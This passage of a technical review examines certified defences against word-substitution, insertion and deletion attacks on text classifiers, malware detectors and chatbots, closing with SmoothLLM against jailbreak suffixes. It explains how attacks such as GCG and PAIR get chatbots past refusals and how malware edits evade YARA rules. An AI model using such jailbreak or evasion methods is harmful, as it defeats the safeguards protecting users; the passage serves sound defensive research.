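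A later rerun by Huang, Marchant and colleagues (*CERT-ED*, 2024) fits this explanation. It obtained median radii for RanMASK on AG News of 2, 4 and 4 with 80%, 90% and 95% of the words hidden, where Zeng and colleagues had reported 3, 5 and 5. *MaskPure* (2024), another defence built on random masking, follows a similar procedure and may repeat the same miscount. It reports a radius of one word with only 10% of the words hidden, although an altered word would show in 90% of the copies. RanMASK's results are therefore better read as four words on AG News and one on SST-2, and both figures still rely on the estimate of β.

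### Accuracy under attack

With 90% of the words hidden, RanMASK raised accuracy on AG News from 15.8% to 55.1% under TextFooler, from 26.7% to 41.1% under BERT-Attack and from 33.0% to 57.5% under DeepWordBug. Accuracy on unaltered articles fell by three to six points.

Some of this gain, like SAFER's high scores, arises because a vote count gives the attacks little to guide their search. When Zeng and colleagues averaged the base classifier's scores instead of counting votes, accuracy was 42.7% under TextFooler, 45.4% under DeepWordBug and 30.0% under BERT-Attack, the last barely above the undefended model. The difference was much larger with light masking. A version built on BERT that hid only 5% of the words scored 68.6% under TextFooler with votes and 13.2% with averaged scores. The 68.6% figure makes light masking look like a strong defence, though it certifies nothing. Zeng and colleagues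 recommend averaged scores for testing a defence.

*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) reports the related finding that random masking withstood attacks best when a single masked copy decided the answer, and became more vulnerable as more copies contributed. Averaging over more copies should make the answer steadier, so the paper attributes most of the robustness to confusing the attack. MAYA, an attack that can rewrite phrases as well as single words, did more damage, cutting RanMASK's accuracy on AG News to 19.8% in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023).

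On SST-2, Zeng and colleagues hid only 30% of the words, to preserve accuracy. Plain masking raised accuracy under TextFooler from 5.4% to 12.9%. A variant that used a language model to hide improbable words more often reached 23.4%, on the reasoning that an attacker's replacements tend to look out of place. The theorem doesn't cover this variant, because changing one word can alter how often the others stay visible, so the original and the altered text no longer produce their shared copies equally often. Even uniform masking could not provide a certificate at this rate, since it leaves an altered word visible in about 70% of the copies.

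### Restoring the hidden words

Heavy masking hurts most when the answer depends on a few words. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a sentence whose only positive word is "love". Once the system hides more than half of the words, most copies no longer contain "love", so most votes are based on words that don't show the sentiment is positive. This is why RanMASK did no better than guessing on SST-2 with 90% of the words hidden. A news article usually contains several words that point to its topic, so some are likely to remain visible. But in articles of 11 to 20 words, 90% masking leaves only one or two visible, and RanMASK's accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 93.1% for the undefended model.

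Training on masked text reduces the loss, but it requires access to the model's weights, which users of a commercial language model don't have. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, instead asked Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions, to repair its own input. Given a few worked examples, Alpaca filled the gaps in each masked copy with words that made a fluent sentence, then classified the completed text. The system then took a vote over the labels. When masking was so heavy that any completion would be a guess, the system removed the mask symbols and classified the remaining words.

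Self-denoising labelled 90.0% of unaltered SST-2 sentences correctly, compared with 84.0% for RanMASK and 89.0% for Alpaca alone. When DeepWordBug could alter up to 10% of the words, self-denoising was 64.5% accurate and RanMASK 52.5%. Under the same attack on AG News, the figures were 70.0% and 58.0%. For attacks on 5% of the words, Zhang and colleagues report that certified accuracy was 11.5% higher than RanMASK's on SST-2 and 26.3% higher on AG News. These are probably relative gains, because the percentages they give for the attack results are relative. They also ran RanMASK on Alpaca without any training on masked text, so the comparison shows that restoration helps when a model cannot be retrained, but not that it works better than training.

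The proof still holds when Alpaca fills in the masked words before the text is classified. Alpaca receives only the masked copy, so Alpaca and the classifier together form a single base classifier that takes masked text and returns a label. If every altered word is masked, this combined classifier receives the same input whether or not the text was attacked. Alpaca may fill the gaps differently from one run to the next, but the probability of each label is the same for both texts. The loss is therefore still at most Δ, and the plain bound applies.

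For the proof to apply, the restoring model must not see the full text, and the masking rate must not depend on it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one could try several rates for a given text when computing its certificate. If the system also used whichever rate worked best for each text, an altered text might get a different rate, and so a different smoothed classifier from the one the proof covers. Fixing the rate in advance avoids this. Zhang and colleagues' certificates have another weakness, because they reuse RanMASK's certification procedure, including the estimate of β and possibly the extra word.

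Restoration is also slow. With RanMASK's sample sizes of 1,000 copies to choose the label and 5,000 to certify it, one text would need 6,000 completions and 6,000 classifications. Zhang and colleagues name running time as the main limitation. A follow-up, *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024), adds tests on jailbreak prompts, which try to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules. Self-denoising blocked more of these prompts as the masking increased, unlike the two comparison methods, which did not restore the text.

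### CluCERT

CluCERT, the 2025 method that fills gaps with synonyms of the hidden words, is designed to restore text more reliably and with less computation. A language model ranks the input's words by importance, and the system keeps a fixed number of the highest-ranked ones. It then makes 1,000 copies, replacing random words in each with synonyms, mainly from WordNet. Another model turns each copy into a vector that represents its meaning. The system groups similar vectors and takes a vote among only the copies in the largest group.

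Wang and colleagues compared average certified radii with ChatGPT-3.5 as the base classifier, giving every method the same shortened inputs. The third collection, GSM8K, contains math word problems.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Self-denoising | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

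CluCERT was about 6.8 times faster than self-denoising, because looking up a synonym takes much less time than running a language model. With Vicuna as the language model, the TextBugger attack succeeded on 29.8% of AG News texts against CluCERT, compared with 34.4% against self-denoising and 47.1% against RanMASK.

However, the radii in the table are not proven. Unlike self-denoising, CluCERT uses the hidden words to find their synonyms, so the attacker's word can still influence copies that hide it, as when "bad" becomes "poor". Wang and colleagues also replace their version of β with the vote share, and they state that this assumes the model's answers are independent of the attacker's choice of positions.

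Even if the restoring step were sound, filtering could make a narrow majority look safe without making it any harder to overturn. Take 1,000 copies of a 40-word text with four words visible in each. Suppose 600 copies vote for label A and 400 for B, and the copies group by label. The filter keeps the 600, the vote becomes unanimous, and the formula certifies the answer against changes to six words. Without the filter, A's 60% would not certify it against even two. An attacker who alters two words can affect about 192 copies. If all of these switch from A to B, the count becomes 408 to 592, the filter keeps the other group, and the smoothed classifier answers B unanimously.

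A filter can be compatible with the proof if it evaluates each masked copy independently and the rejected copies still count towards the total. "Rejected" is then another label that the base classifier can give. CluCERT's filter meets neither condition, because whether it keeps a copy depends on all the others, and the system recalculates the vote shares from only the copies that remain. Wang and colleagues prove that clustering enlarges the radius, assuming that it raises the winning label's share and lowers every other label's. The theorem doesn't cover what an attacker can do to the clusters.

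The shortening step also means that the radius counts changes to the shortened text, while the attacker edits the full prompt. Replacing a single word could change the importance ranking and bring several different words into the shortened text, so one edit to the prompt may count as several under the certificate.

Such a certificate may not even be desirable for GSM8K, because changing a single word in a mathematical problem, such as "three apples" to "four apples", can change the right answer. The same is true of changing "good" to "bad" in a film review.

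## Inserted and deleted words: random deletion and Text-CRS

A single word inserted near the start of a text takes it outside RanMASK's certificate, because every later word moves along by one place. Attacks such as CLARE and BAE-I can insert words, using a language model to find ones that fit the context. Huang and colleagues show a spam message into which CLARE inserted two words in an attack on an undefended filter. Their system, CERT-ED, labels the message as spam with a certified radius of three edits, which covers both insertions. It gets this radius by deleting words at random instead of masking them.

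### Random deletion

The method comes from *RS-Del*. It makes many copies of a sequence, deletes each element of each copy independently with probability p, closes the gaps, classifies the shortened copies and takes a vote over the results. In a text, the elements are words. With p = 0.9, a copy of a 40-word text keeps four words on average, and about 1.5% of the copies are empty.

The method works for insertions because it closes the gaps left by deleted words. Suppose an attacker changes "I did not like the film" to "I did not really like the film". Random deletion can reduce either text to "not film", which shows no trace of "really". If the noise masked words instead, a copy of the original would have two mask symbols between "not" and "film" and a copy of the altered text would have three, so the two texts could never produce the same copy.

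The noise only deletes words, but the certificate covers insertions, deletions and substitutions. The noise doesn't have to match the attack, as long as it gives similar texts similar distributions of noisy copies. Deletion does this by reducing similar texts to the same shorter texts.

### What the vote proves about edits

Take substitutions first. If the attacker replaces r words, the noise deletes all r of those positions with probability pʳ, in the original and in the altered text alike. The words that remain are then drawn from the same list in the same way, so these copies have the same distribution and get the same votes. Only the other copies, a share of 1 − pʳ, can differ. With two labels, the winning label therefore keeps its majority if

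pA − (1 − pʳ) > ½

Insertions do slightly less damage. The altered text still contains every word of the original, and with probability pʳ the noise deletes all r inserted words. The winning label's share on the altered text is therefore at least pʳ × pA, and the prediction is certified if this bound exceeds one half.

Deletions can change the vote much less. If an attacker deletes r words, any copy of the shortened text is also a possible copy of the original, one from which the noise deleted the same r words. Such copies make up a share pʳ of the original's copies. At worst, every vote against the winning label came from this group, so the share of votes against it can rise from 1 − pA to at most (1 − pA)/pʳ. If the original vote was nearly unanimous, this share stays small until many words are deleted.

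With p = 0.9 and 95% of the votes for the winning label, the three conditions certify five substitutions, six insertions or 21 deletions. An attacker who can mix these edits does best to use only substitutions, because each one both removes a shared word and adds a foreign one. The radius for edits of any kind is therefore the same as the radius for substitutions.

To handle mixed edits together, the proof aligns the two texts along a longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that occurs in both in the same order, possibly with other words in between. It then compares the copies in which the noise has deleted everything outside that list. *RS-Del* uses this alignment because the Neyman–Pearson argument is intractable here, as it would require the probability of every copy under both texts, and one copy can arise in many ways. For example, if a review uses "the" several times before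 "film", the "the" in the copy "the film" could be any of them. The proof leaves out any overlap between the two sets of copies that this one alignment misses. The certificate is still valid, but unlike RanMASK's plain bound, it may be smaller than the votes could justify.

### Malware

*RS-Del* tested the method on malware detection, where the input is a program's bytes in sequence. Malware authors routinely add, remove and overwrite bytes without breaking the program. The base classifier was MalConv, a convolutional network that reads raw bytes, trained on files with most of their bytes deleted. The results below are for Sleipnir2, a collection of Windows programs. The last column gives the radius for a unanimous vote, calculated from the formula.

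| Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median certified radius (bytes) | Largest possible radius (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | – | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 13 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

For at least half of the files, the vote was so one-sided that the radius came close to its maximum. The classifier can work with so few of the bytes because programs are long. The median radius of 137 bytes was 0.0555% of the file, which implies a typical size of about 250,000 bytes, so a copy with 99.5% of its bytes deleted still has over a thousand left. Accuracy fell more on VTFeed, a second collection, dropping from 98.9% to 92.1% with 97% of the bytes deleted and to 86.9% with 99% deleted.

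At a radius of 128 bytes, certified accuracy on Sleipnir2 was 91%. Each certificate took a few thousand runs of the base classifier, whereas checking every file within 128 edits would take more than 10³⁰⁸ runs.

Whether 128 bytes is a useful distance depends on the attack. It compares well with YARA, a widely used tool that searches files for fixed patterns. When RS-Del ran a commercial set of YARA rules on a sample of programs, fewer than 128 bytes triggered 83% of the matches, so an attacker could evade most of these rules with fewer than 128 edits. Attacks on neural detectors often change more. RS-Del tested six published attacks with no limit on the number of edits, and four of them produced files well outside any distance the method could certify. Random deletion still lowered the success rate of four of the six attacks on both collections. The success rate of the Disp attack, which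 had no known defence, fell by 20 percentage points.

For a malware filter, missing malware is worse than flagging a harmless file, and the certificates can reflect this. The system can lower its threshold so that it labels a file malicious even when fewer than half of the file's copies look malicious. With 99.5% of the bytes deleted, this raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without loss of accuracy. By the formula, a radius that large requires a threshold of about 5%, which would limit certificates for files labelled harmless to about 11 bytes.

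Random deletion can also remove whole machine instructions instead of single bytes if a disassembler first groups the bytes into instructions. The radius then counts edited instructions. When random deletion and masking removed the same share of the bytes, random deletion had higher certified accuracy at every radius, although the masking certificate covers only overwritten bytes.

### CERT-ED: words and several labels

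*RS-Del* can handle more than two labels, but the winning label must then keep more than half of the votes. In CERT-ED, Huang and colleagues also measured the runner-up's share. An attack with r substitutions can take at most 1 − pʳ from the winner and give at most the same amount to the runner-up, so the answer is safe if

pA − pB > 2(1 − pʳ)

This has the same form as SAFER's condition, with p in place of each word's overlap. Solved for r, it gives the certified radius

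r = log((2 + pB − pA)/2) / log p, rounded down

where pA is a lower bound on the winner's share and pB an upper bound on the runner-up's. If the winner has 48% of the votes and the runner-up 12%, deleting 90% of the words certifies one edit. The rule based on a majority could not certify this text at all.

When confidence is total, pA is 1, pB is 0, and the radius reaches its maximum of log ½ / log p. That maximum is three words when p is 80%, six at 90%, 13 at 95% and 68 at 99%, regardless of the length of the text. RanMASK has almost the same maximum when it hides the same share of words as random deletion removes. Covering insertions and deletions as well therefore does not reduce the largest possible radius.

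Huang and colleagues used RoBERTa as the base classifier and trained it separately on each of five collections, with words deleted at random. Besides AG News and IMDB, they used Spam-assassin (emails), LUN (reliable and unreliable news) and SatNews (real and satirical news). They argue that attackers have more reason to target spam and fake-news filters than a system that sorts news by topic. For each text, they used 1,000 copies to choose the label and 4,000 to compute the radius, with 95% confidence. A unanimous vote over 4,000 copies still reaches the four ceilings above when sampling error is taken into account.

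With 90% of the words deleted or masked, the results on the full test sets were:

| Collection | Average words | Undefended accuracy | RanMASK: accuracy | RanMASK: median radius | CERT-ED: accuracy | CERT-ED: median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.8% | 92.4% | 4 | 91.7% | 3 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5% | 86.9% | 2 | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam-assassin | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 6 | 97.8% | 6 |
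| LUN | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9% | 6 | 98.3% | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 4 | 93.2% | 5 |

The radii count different things. RanMASK's four words on SatNews are four substitutions, while CERT-ED's five can be any mixture of edits.

Masking does better on short texts and deletion on long ones. Masking preserves each word's position and the length of the text, which helps when only four words are visible. In a long text, it leaves the classifier with hundreds of mask symbols, which Huang and colleagues suspect may confuse it. On the longest quarter of the IMDB reviews, which average 461 words, CERT-ED labelled 87.3% correctly and RanMASK 81.9%. When RanMASK masked 95% of the words, its accuracy on IMDB fell to 50%, no better than guessing, but CERT-ED was still 85.6% accurate after deleting the same share.

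The subject of a text affects the results as much as its length. IMDB reviews are about as long as the emails in Spam-assassin, but their median radius was much smaller at every deletion rate from 80% upwards. With 99% of the words deleted, the median radius was six words for IMDB and 25 for Spam-assassin, with accuracies of 68.0% and 84.2%. Signs of spam recur throughout a message, so some are likely to survive deletion. On AG News, accuracy fell to 25.1% at the 99% rate, about the same as guessing among four topics. At that rate, about two thirds of the copies of a 38-word article have no words left.

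Deleting words also saves time, since the classifier reads shorter texts. Certifying a SatNews article took 5.8 seconds on average with CERT-ED and 17.8 seconds with RanMASK. For AG News, the times were 2.4 and 4.0 seconds. Each pass through the SatNews training data took 101 seconds with CERT-ED, compared with 461 for RanMASK and 260 for training without noise.

### Certified cardinality

To compare certificates that use different distances, Huang and colleagues count the texts that each one covers and call this number the certified cardinality. For a 38-word text and a vocabulary of 50,265 words, the size they assumed, a certificate for one substitution covers about 1.9 million texts. A certificate for one edit of any kind covers those and about 2 million more, nearly all of them made by insertion. For larger edit distances, the exact count takes a lot of computation, so they use a lower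 bound, which is typically about ten times too small.

By this measure, CERT-ED scored higher on the four collections of longer texts. On Spam-assassin with 95% of the words removed, RanMASK's median radius was 11 words and CERT-ED's was 10, but both certificates covered about 10⁶⁷ texts. On SatNews, CERT-ED's certificates covered up to 10¹⁰ times as many texts as RanMASK's at the same certified accuracy.

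A factor of 10¹⁰ amounts to only one or two words of radius, because in a text of several hundred words, one more edit can multiply the number of certified texts by about ten million. Nearly all of these texts are nonsense, since the count includes every word in the vocabulary as an equally good replacement. Certified cardinality is a fair way to compare two kinds of certificate, but a poor measure of how many plausible attacks either one stops.

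### Attacks that insert words

Huang and colleagues also attacked both systems directly, with access to their vote shares. They used 1,000 texts from each collection and removed 90% of the words in each copy. CERT-ED was more robust than RanMASK on all five collections under BERT-Attack, TextFooler and DeepWordBug, none of which adds words. Under the two attacks that can insert words, the results were mixed, and on AG News and IMDB CERT-ED did worse:

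| Attack | AG News: RanMASK | AG News: CERT-ED | IMDB: RanMASK | IMDB: CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 45.1% | 54.4% | 52.4% | 55.3% |
| TextFooler | 48.5% | 56.1% | 53.0% | 54.0% |
| DeepWordBug | 47.7% | 56.9% | 45.9% | 49.9% |
| CLARE | 77.3% | 67.9% | 85.5% | 82.3% |
| BAE-I | 79.6% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 71.1% |

This result seems odd, since CERT-ED's proof covers insertions and RanMASK's does not. It does not contradict the certificates, because the attacks were not limited to the certified radius. Huang and colleagues attribute it to their time limit. They stopped each attack after ten minutes and counted unfinished attacks as failures. CERT-ED runs faster, so an attacker can try more texts in that time. On AG News, CLARE made an average of 8,891 queries to CERT-ED and 4,253 to RanMASK.

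They did not repeat the test with equal numbers of queries, but another of their experiments supports the explanation. They gave both systems the same altered texts, which had already fooled the undefended model, so speed could not affect the results. On AG News, accuracy on CLARE's texts was 90.4% for RanMASK and 90.3% for CERT-ED. On IMDB, RanMASK's ten-point advantage against BAE-I also disappeared, with accuracy of 82.3% for RanMASK and 82.8% for CERT-ED. These texts are a weaker test because they were not made to fool either system, but the results show no particular weakness of random deletion against inserted words.

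The time limit also means that some high scores are not evidence of robustness. Most CLARE and BAE-I attacks on RanMASK ran out of time on IMDB, as did every CLARE attack on both systems on SatNews. RanMASK's 91.2% and CERT-ED's 93.2% under CLARE on SatNews are therefore their accuracies on unaltered articles. CERT-ED's lead under the other three attacks is more convincing, because its speed put it at the same disadvantage there and it still scored higher.

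### A deletion rate that depends on length

A single deletion rate does not suit texts of every length. At a rate of 99%, the classifier still mostly worked on emails, but little or nothing was left of short news articles. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore varies the rate with the number of words in the text.

This complicates the proof, because an attacker who inserts or deletes words also changes the rate. Suppose longer texts get a higher rate. An inserted word then makes every other word slightly more likely to be deleted, and copies of the altered text tend to be shorter than copies of the original. Even the copies from which the inserted word has been deleted no longer occur in the same proportions as copies of the original. The same problem undermined choosing a separate masking rate for each text in self-denoising.

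The solution uses an imaginary opponent, as the Gaussian theorem does. The opponent must assign the winning label to its known share of the original's copies, and chooses copies whose total probability under the altered text is as low as possible. How much rarer a copy becomes depends only on its number of words, so the opponent takes copies in order of length until they make up that share. Huang and colleagues treat this as a knapsack problem, in which the opponent must reach a given weight (probability under the original) with the least total value (probability under the altered text). The bound depends on the lengths of the two texts and the number of words they have in common in the same order, so a program can check every combination of r insertions, deletions and substitutions without going through the texts themselves.

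A refined version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and tunes the deletion rate for each group by experiment. On four language tasks, the two methods raised the median certified cardinality by up to 30 orders of magnitude, with little or no loss of accuracy on unaltered texts. If the vocabulary is about the same size as in the CERT-ED experiments, a gain of 30 orders of magnitude adds four or five words to the certified radius for a text of a few hundred words.

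### Text-CRS

Text-CRS takes another approach to the same attacks. Instead of deleting words, it represents each text as a list of word vectors with a fixed number of places, n, and fills unused places with blanks. It then describes four kinds of attack as a change of order, a change to the vectors, or both:

| Attack | Change of order | Change to the vectors | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | None | A synonym's vector replaces the word's | Random synonyms, with closer ones more likely |
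| Reordering | Words move | None | Random shuffling within groups of words |
| Insertion | The new word moves from the end to its place | The new word's vector replaces the last one | Complete shuffling and Gaussian noise on the vectors |
| Deletion | A blank moves to the end | A blank replaces the word's vector | Complete shuffling and random blanking |

Each kind of noise has its own certificate. The synonym certificate ranks a word's synonyms by similarity and adds up the ranks of the replacements. A radius of 200 covers replacing every word in a 50-word sentence with its fourth-closest synonym. The reordering certificate adds up how many places each word moves. If the noise shuffles words in groups of λ, the radius is λ(pA − pB), which cannot exceed λ. For insertions, the Gaussian theorem gives a radius for the distance between the old and new vectors. For deletions, the certificate counts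 the words replaced by blanks. The certificate covers an attack that inserts or deletes words only if the attack stays within two radii, one for word order and one for the vectors.

The developers of Text-CRS certified 500 texts from each of three collections, using 100,000 noisy copies per text. These are their best certified accuracies with BERT:

| Attack | AG News | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
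| Synonym substitution | 92.8% | 93.6% | 89.6% |
| Reordering | 95.6% | 94.8% | 92.4% |
| Insertion | 93.6% | 94.4% | 90.8% |
| Deletion | 94.6% | 93.8% | 91.4% |

For synonyms, the corresponding figures on IMDB were 86.4% for SAFER and 84.8% for causal-intervention smoothing. Undefended BERT reached 93.7%, 94.4% and 91.5% on the three collections, so certification appears to reduce accuracy very little when every correct answer with a certificate is counted, however small the certificate. Very small certificates are easy to get, and the table doesn't specify how many words an attacker could change.

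Text-CRS also reports average certified accuracies of 77% to 88% under five actual attacks, two of which insert words. The texts certified in this test had already fooled an undefended model. The smoothed classifier therefore labels most of these altered texts correctly, with a certificate around each, but the results don't show that a certificate issued for the original text would have covered the attack.

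### Text-CRS and edit distance

In an appendix to the CERT-ED paper, Huang and colleagues calculated how large the two radii must be to cover every deletion of r words. Suppose the first word is deleted from a 100-word text that fills all of its places. Text-CRS represents this deletion by replacing the word with a blank and then moving the blank to the end. The blank moves 99 places and the other 99 words each move forward by one, for a total of 198. In general, deleting the first r of n words requires a reordering radius of 2r(n − r), as long as r is at most half of n.

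For deletions, Text-CRS shuffles the whole text, so λ is n and the reordering radius is n(pA − pB). When n is 100, the radius is only 100 even with total confidence, which is too small to cover the 198 places. The same is true for any n above 2, because 2(n − 1) is then larger than n. The certificate therefore covers only an edit distance of zero.

It can still cover some deletions. Deleting the 60th word of the same text moves words by a total of 80 places, which is within the radius if the winning label leads by more than 80 percentage points. But an edit distance of one includes deletions at every position, and the attacker chooses the position.

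Insertions raise the same problem with word order and a second problem with the word vectors. To cover the insertion of any word, the Gaussian radius would have to be at least the largest distance between two word vectors. The radii reported for Text-CRS are smaller, so they cover an inserted word only if its vector is close enough to that of the word it displaces. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues repeat the conclusion that Text-CRS typically fails to cover edits of any number.

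For deletions, however, the weakness is in the formula, not the noise. A complete shuffle puts the words in a random order regardless of their original order. Texts that differ only in word order therefore produce exactly the same distribution of copies, so no reordering can change the vote. Text-CRS relies on this in its proof for combined changes of order and vectors, but its formula still caps the reordering radius at n.

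Without the cap, the certificate only has to account for one blanked word per deletion, and the argument from RS-Del applies. In that argument, r deletions can raise the share of votes against the winning label to at most (1 − pA)/pʳ, where p is here the chance that the noise blanks a word. If the noise blanks half of the words and the winning label has 95% of the votes, this certifies three deletions anywhere in the text. The published certificate is much weaker, so the appendix is right about what Text-CRS proves but wrong about the most that could be proved with its deletion noise. No similar improvement is available for insertions, because Text-CRS handles them with Gaussian noise on the vectors.

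The shuffle also prevents the smoothed classifier from using word order, so it must give "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" the same label. That may be acceptable where order matters little, as in sorting news by topic, and the shuffle protects against a complete rearrangement of a long text, which would take far more edits than CERT-ED can certify. Random deletion keeps the surviving words in order and, unlike Text-CRS, provides a guarantee against arbitrary insertions, deletions and substitutions together.

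## SmoothLLM: random character changes to a chatbot's prompt

Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the chatbot to answer such a request anyway. One common kind follows the request with a suffix, a string of characters that looks like gibberish but makes the model comply. The search program GCG finds these suffixes, using about 256,000 queries to the model for each one.

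Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that such suffixes are fragile. GCG succeeded with 98% of harmful requests on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, two openly available chatbots. When the researchers overwrote a random tenth of each suffix's characters, both rates fell below 1%. Their defence, SmoothLLM, therefore runs the chatbot on several randomly altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote. The idea comes from randomized smoothing, but the guarantee depends on an assumption about the attack.

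### A vote on whether the answers are harmful

SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt, typically 20 or fewer, and alters a share q of the characters in each. It has three kinds of noise. Swap noise replaces randomly chosen characters with random ones, patch noise replaces a run of neighbouring characters, and insert noise adds a random character after each chosen one. SmoothLLM doesn't detect whether a prompt contains an adversarial suffix or where it starts, so the noise can also alter the request itself.

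The chatbot answers every copy, and a separate program, the judge, labels each answer as harmful or safe. If more than half of the answers are harmful, SmoothLLM returns one of the harmful answers. Otherwise, including in a tie, it returns one of the safe ones.

In the GCG tests, the judge was a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry", and any answer that contained none of them counted as harmful. This caused errors when the noise was heavy. With 20% of the characters changed, Llama 2 sometimes replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and the judge counted that reply as a successful jailbreak. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) reports better results for SmoothLLM when the judge is Llama Guard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe content, but this requires running a second model.

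### When voting helps

Let s be the chance that a single noisy copy of an attacked prompt gets a safe answer. SmoothLLM returns a safe answer if at least half of the N copies do, which happens with probability

P(safe) = Σ C(N, t) × sᵗ × (1 − s)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

This is the chance that a biased coin lands heads in at least half of N tosses. It gives the following values:

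| Chance that one copy is safe | 2 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

Voting amplifies the tendency of a single copy. If one copy is safe 70% of the time, using ten copies raises this to 95%. If one copy is safe only 40% of the time, ten copies lower it to 37% and twenty to 24%, so adding copies makes the defence worse. Ten copies are safer than one only if each copy is safe more than about 42% of the time. Two copies always do better than one, because SmoothLLM then returns a harmful answer only if both copies produce one.

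### The k-unstable assumption

To turn this formula into a guarantee, Robey and colleagues need a value for s, the chance that a copy is safe. They assume that the suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails if at least k of the suffix's characters have changed and succeeds otherwise. Then s is the chance that the noise changes at least k of those characters.

Suppose the prompt has m characters, L of them in the suffix, and swap noise overwrites M. The chance that exactly i of the overwritten characters lie in the suffix is

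H(i) = C(L, i) × C(m − L, M − i) / C(m, M)

Robey and colleagues print C(M, i) instead of C(L, i), but this must be a mistake, because the probabilities would then not add up to one. The full formula for s multiplies each H(i) by the chance that at least k of those i characters really change, then adds up the results from i = k upwards. That chance is close to one because the noise draws from an alphabet of 100 characters, so only one replacement in a hundred matches the original.

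The attacked prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. At these lengths, the formulas give:

| Changes needed to break the attack (k) | 5% noise: one copy safe | 5% noise: ten copies | 10% noise: one copy safe | 10% noise: ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.99 | over 0.999 |
| 8 | 0.01 | under 0.001 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

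When SmoothLLM randomly changes 5% of a prompt's characters, it almost always stops an adversarial suffix that fails once two of its characters change, but it is useless against one that fails only after eight changes.

SmoothLLM's certificate is conditional on k, which describes how a particular suffix acts on a particular model, whereas a Gaussian certificate needs only the votes on the input at hand. The defender can't know k for a suffix that nobody has found yet, and an attacker who knows about the defence has a reason to look for suffixes with a larger k. The noise alters the request as well as the suffix, but the definition of k-unstable leaves the request untouched. The proof also relies on the unstated assumption that this makes no difference.

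More copies or better statistics would not remove the condition, because this noise never erases the whole suffix. At a rate of 10%, it overwrites 16 of the 168 characters, so every copy keeps at least 79 characters that the attacker chose. Adding noise to the bare request could never produce any of these copies, so votes on them prove nothing about how the chatbot would respond to the bare request, or vice versa. Ten votes would also be too few, because even if all ten agree, the lower bound on the vote share is only 0.501 at the usual one-in-a-thousand risk of error.

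Noise that hides parts of the prompt completely can avoid the k-unstable assumption. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) hide random tokens (words or pieces of words) in the user's message and take a vote on whether the model refuses or complies. The certificate is measured in replaced tokens, as RanMASK's is in replaced words. In their tests on Llama 3, the defence cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. The model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless prompts, compared with 74.3% for character noise.

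But the printed condition is too weak. It requires pA − pB > 1 − 2P, where P is the chance that a copy shows no altered token, whereas RanMASK's argument gives pA − pB > 2 − 2P. When half of the copies show altered tokens, any lead satisfies the printed condition, even though an attacker could cut a 90% majority for refusal to 40%.

### Early results

With swap noise and more than six copies, SmoothLLM brought GCG's success rate below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. Robey and colleagues also tested it against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary language until the chatbot complies. PAIR's average success rate across Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell from 53% to 21%, but on Vicuna it was still 47%.

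A perplexity filter, which rejects prompts to which a language model assigns low probability, worked about as well as SmoothLLM against GCG and needed much less computation. It cut GCG's average success rate on the same four chatbots from 24% to 0.5%, compared with 0.75% for SmoothLLM. SmoothLLM did better against PAIR, where the filter only reduced the success rate to 36%.

The headline figures are also somewhat optimistic, because Robey and colleagues tried 30 combinations of N and q and plotted the best one for each chatbot. With two copies and 10% swap noise, GCG succeeded 13.9% of the time on Vicuna. An attack on two copies succeeds only if it works on both, so it must work on each copy at least 13.9% of the time, far more than the 1% measured when the noise hit only the suffix. The judge may explain part of the difference, because noise on the request produces confused replies that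 the judge counts as harmful.

Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. GCG needs gradients, which SmoothLLM's random character changes and vote do not provide, so they ran it on a substitute that changes tokens instead of characters. The resulting suffixes were no more effective against SmoothLLM than ordinary GCG suffixes. This is limited evidence that SmoothLLM resists adaptive attacks, because they optimised the suffixes for the substitute.

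The claims made for SmoothLLM have become more modest. The 2023 workshop abstract put the attack success rate below one percentage point on "numerous popular LLMs", whereas in the journal version Robey, Wong and colleagues (2025) claim "improved robustness".

### Ordinary answers and running costs

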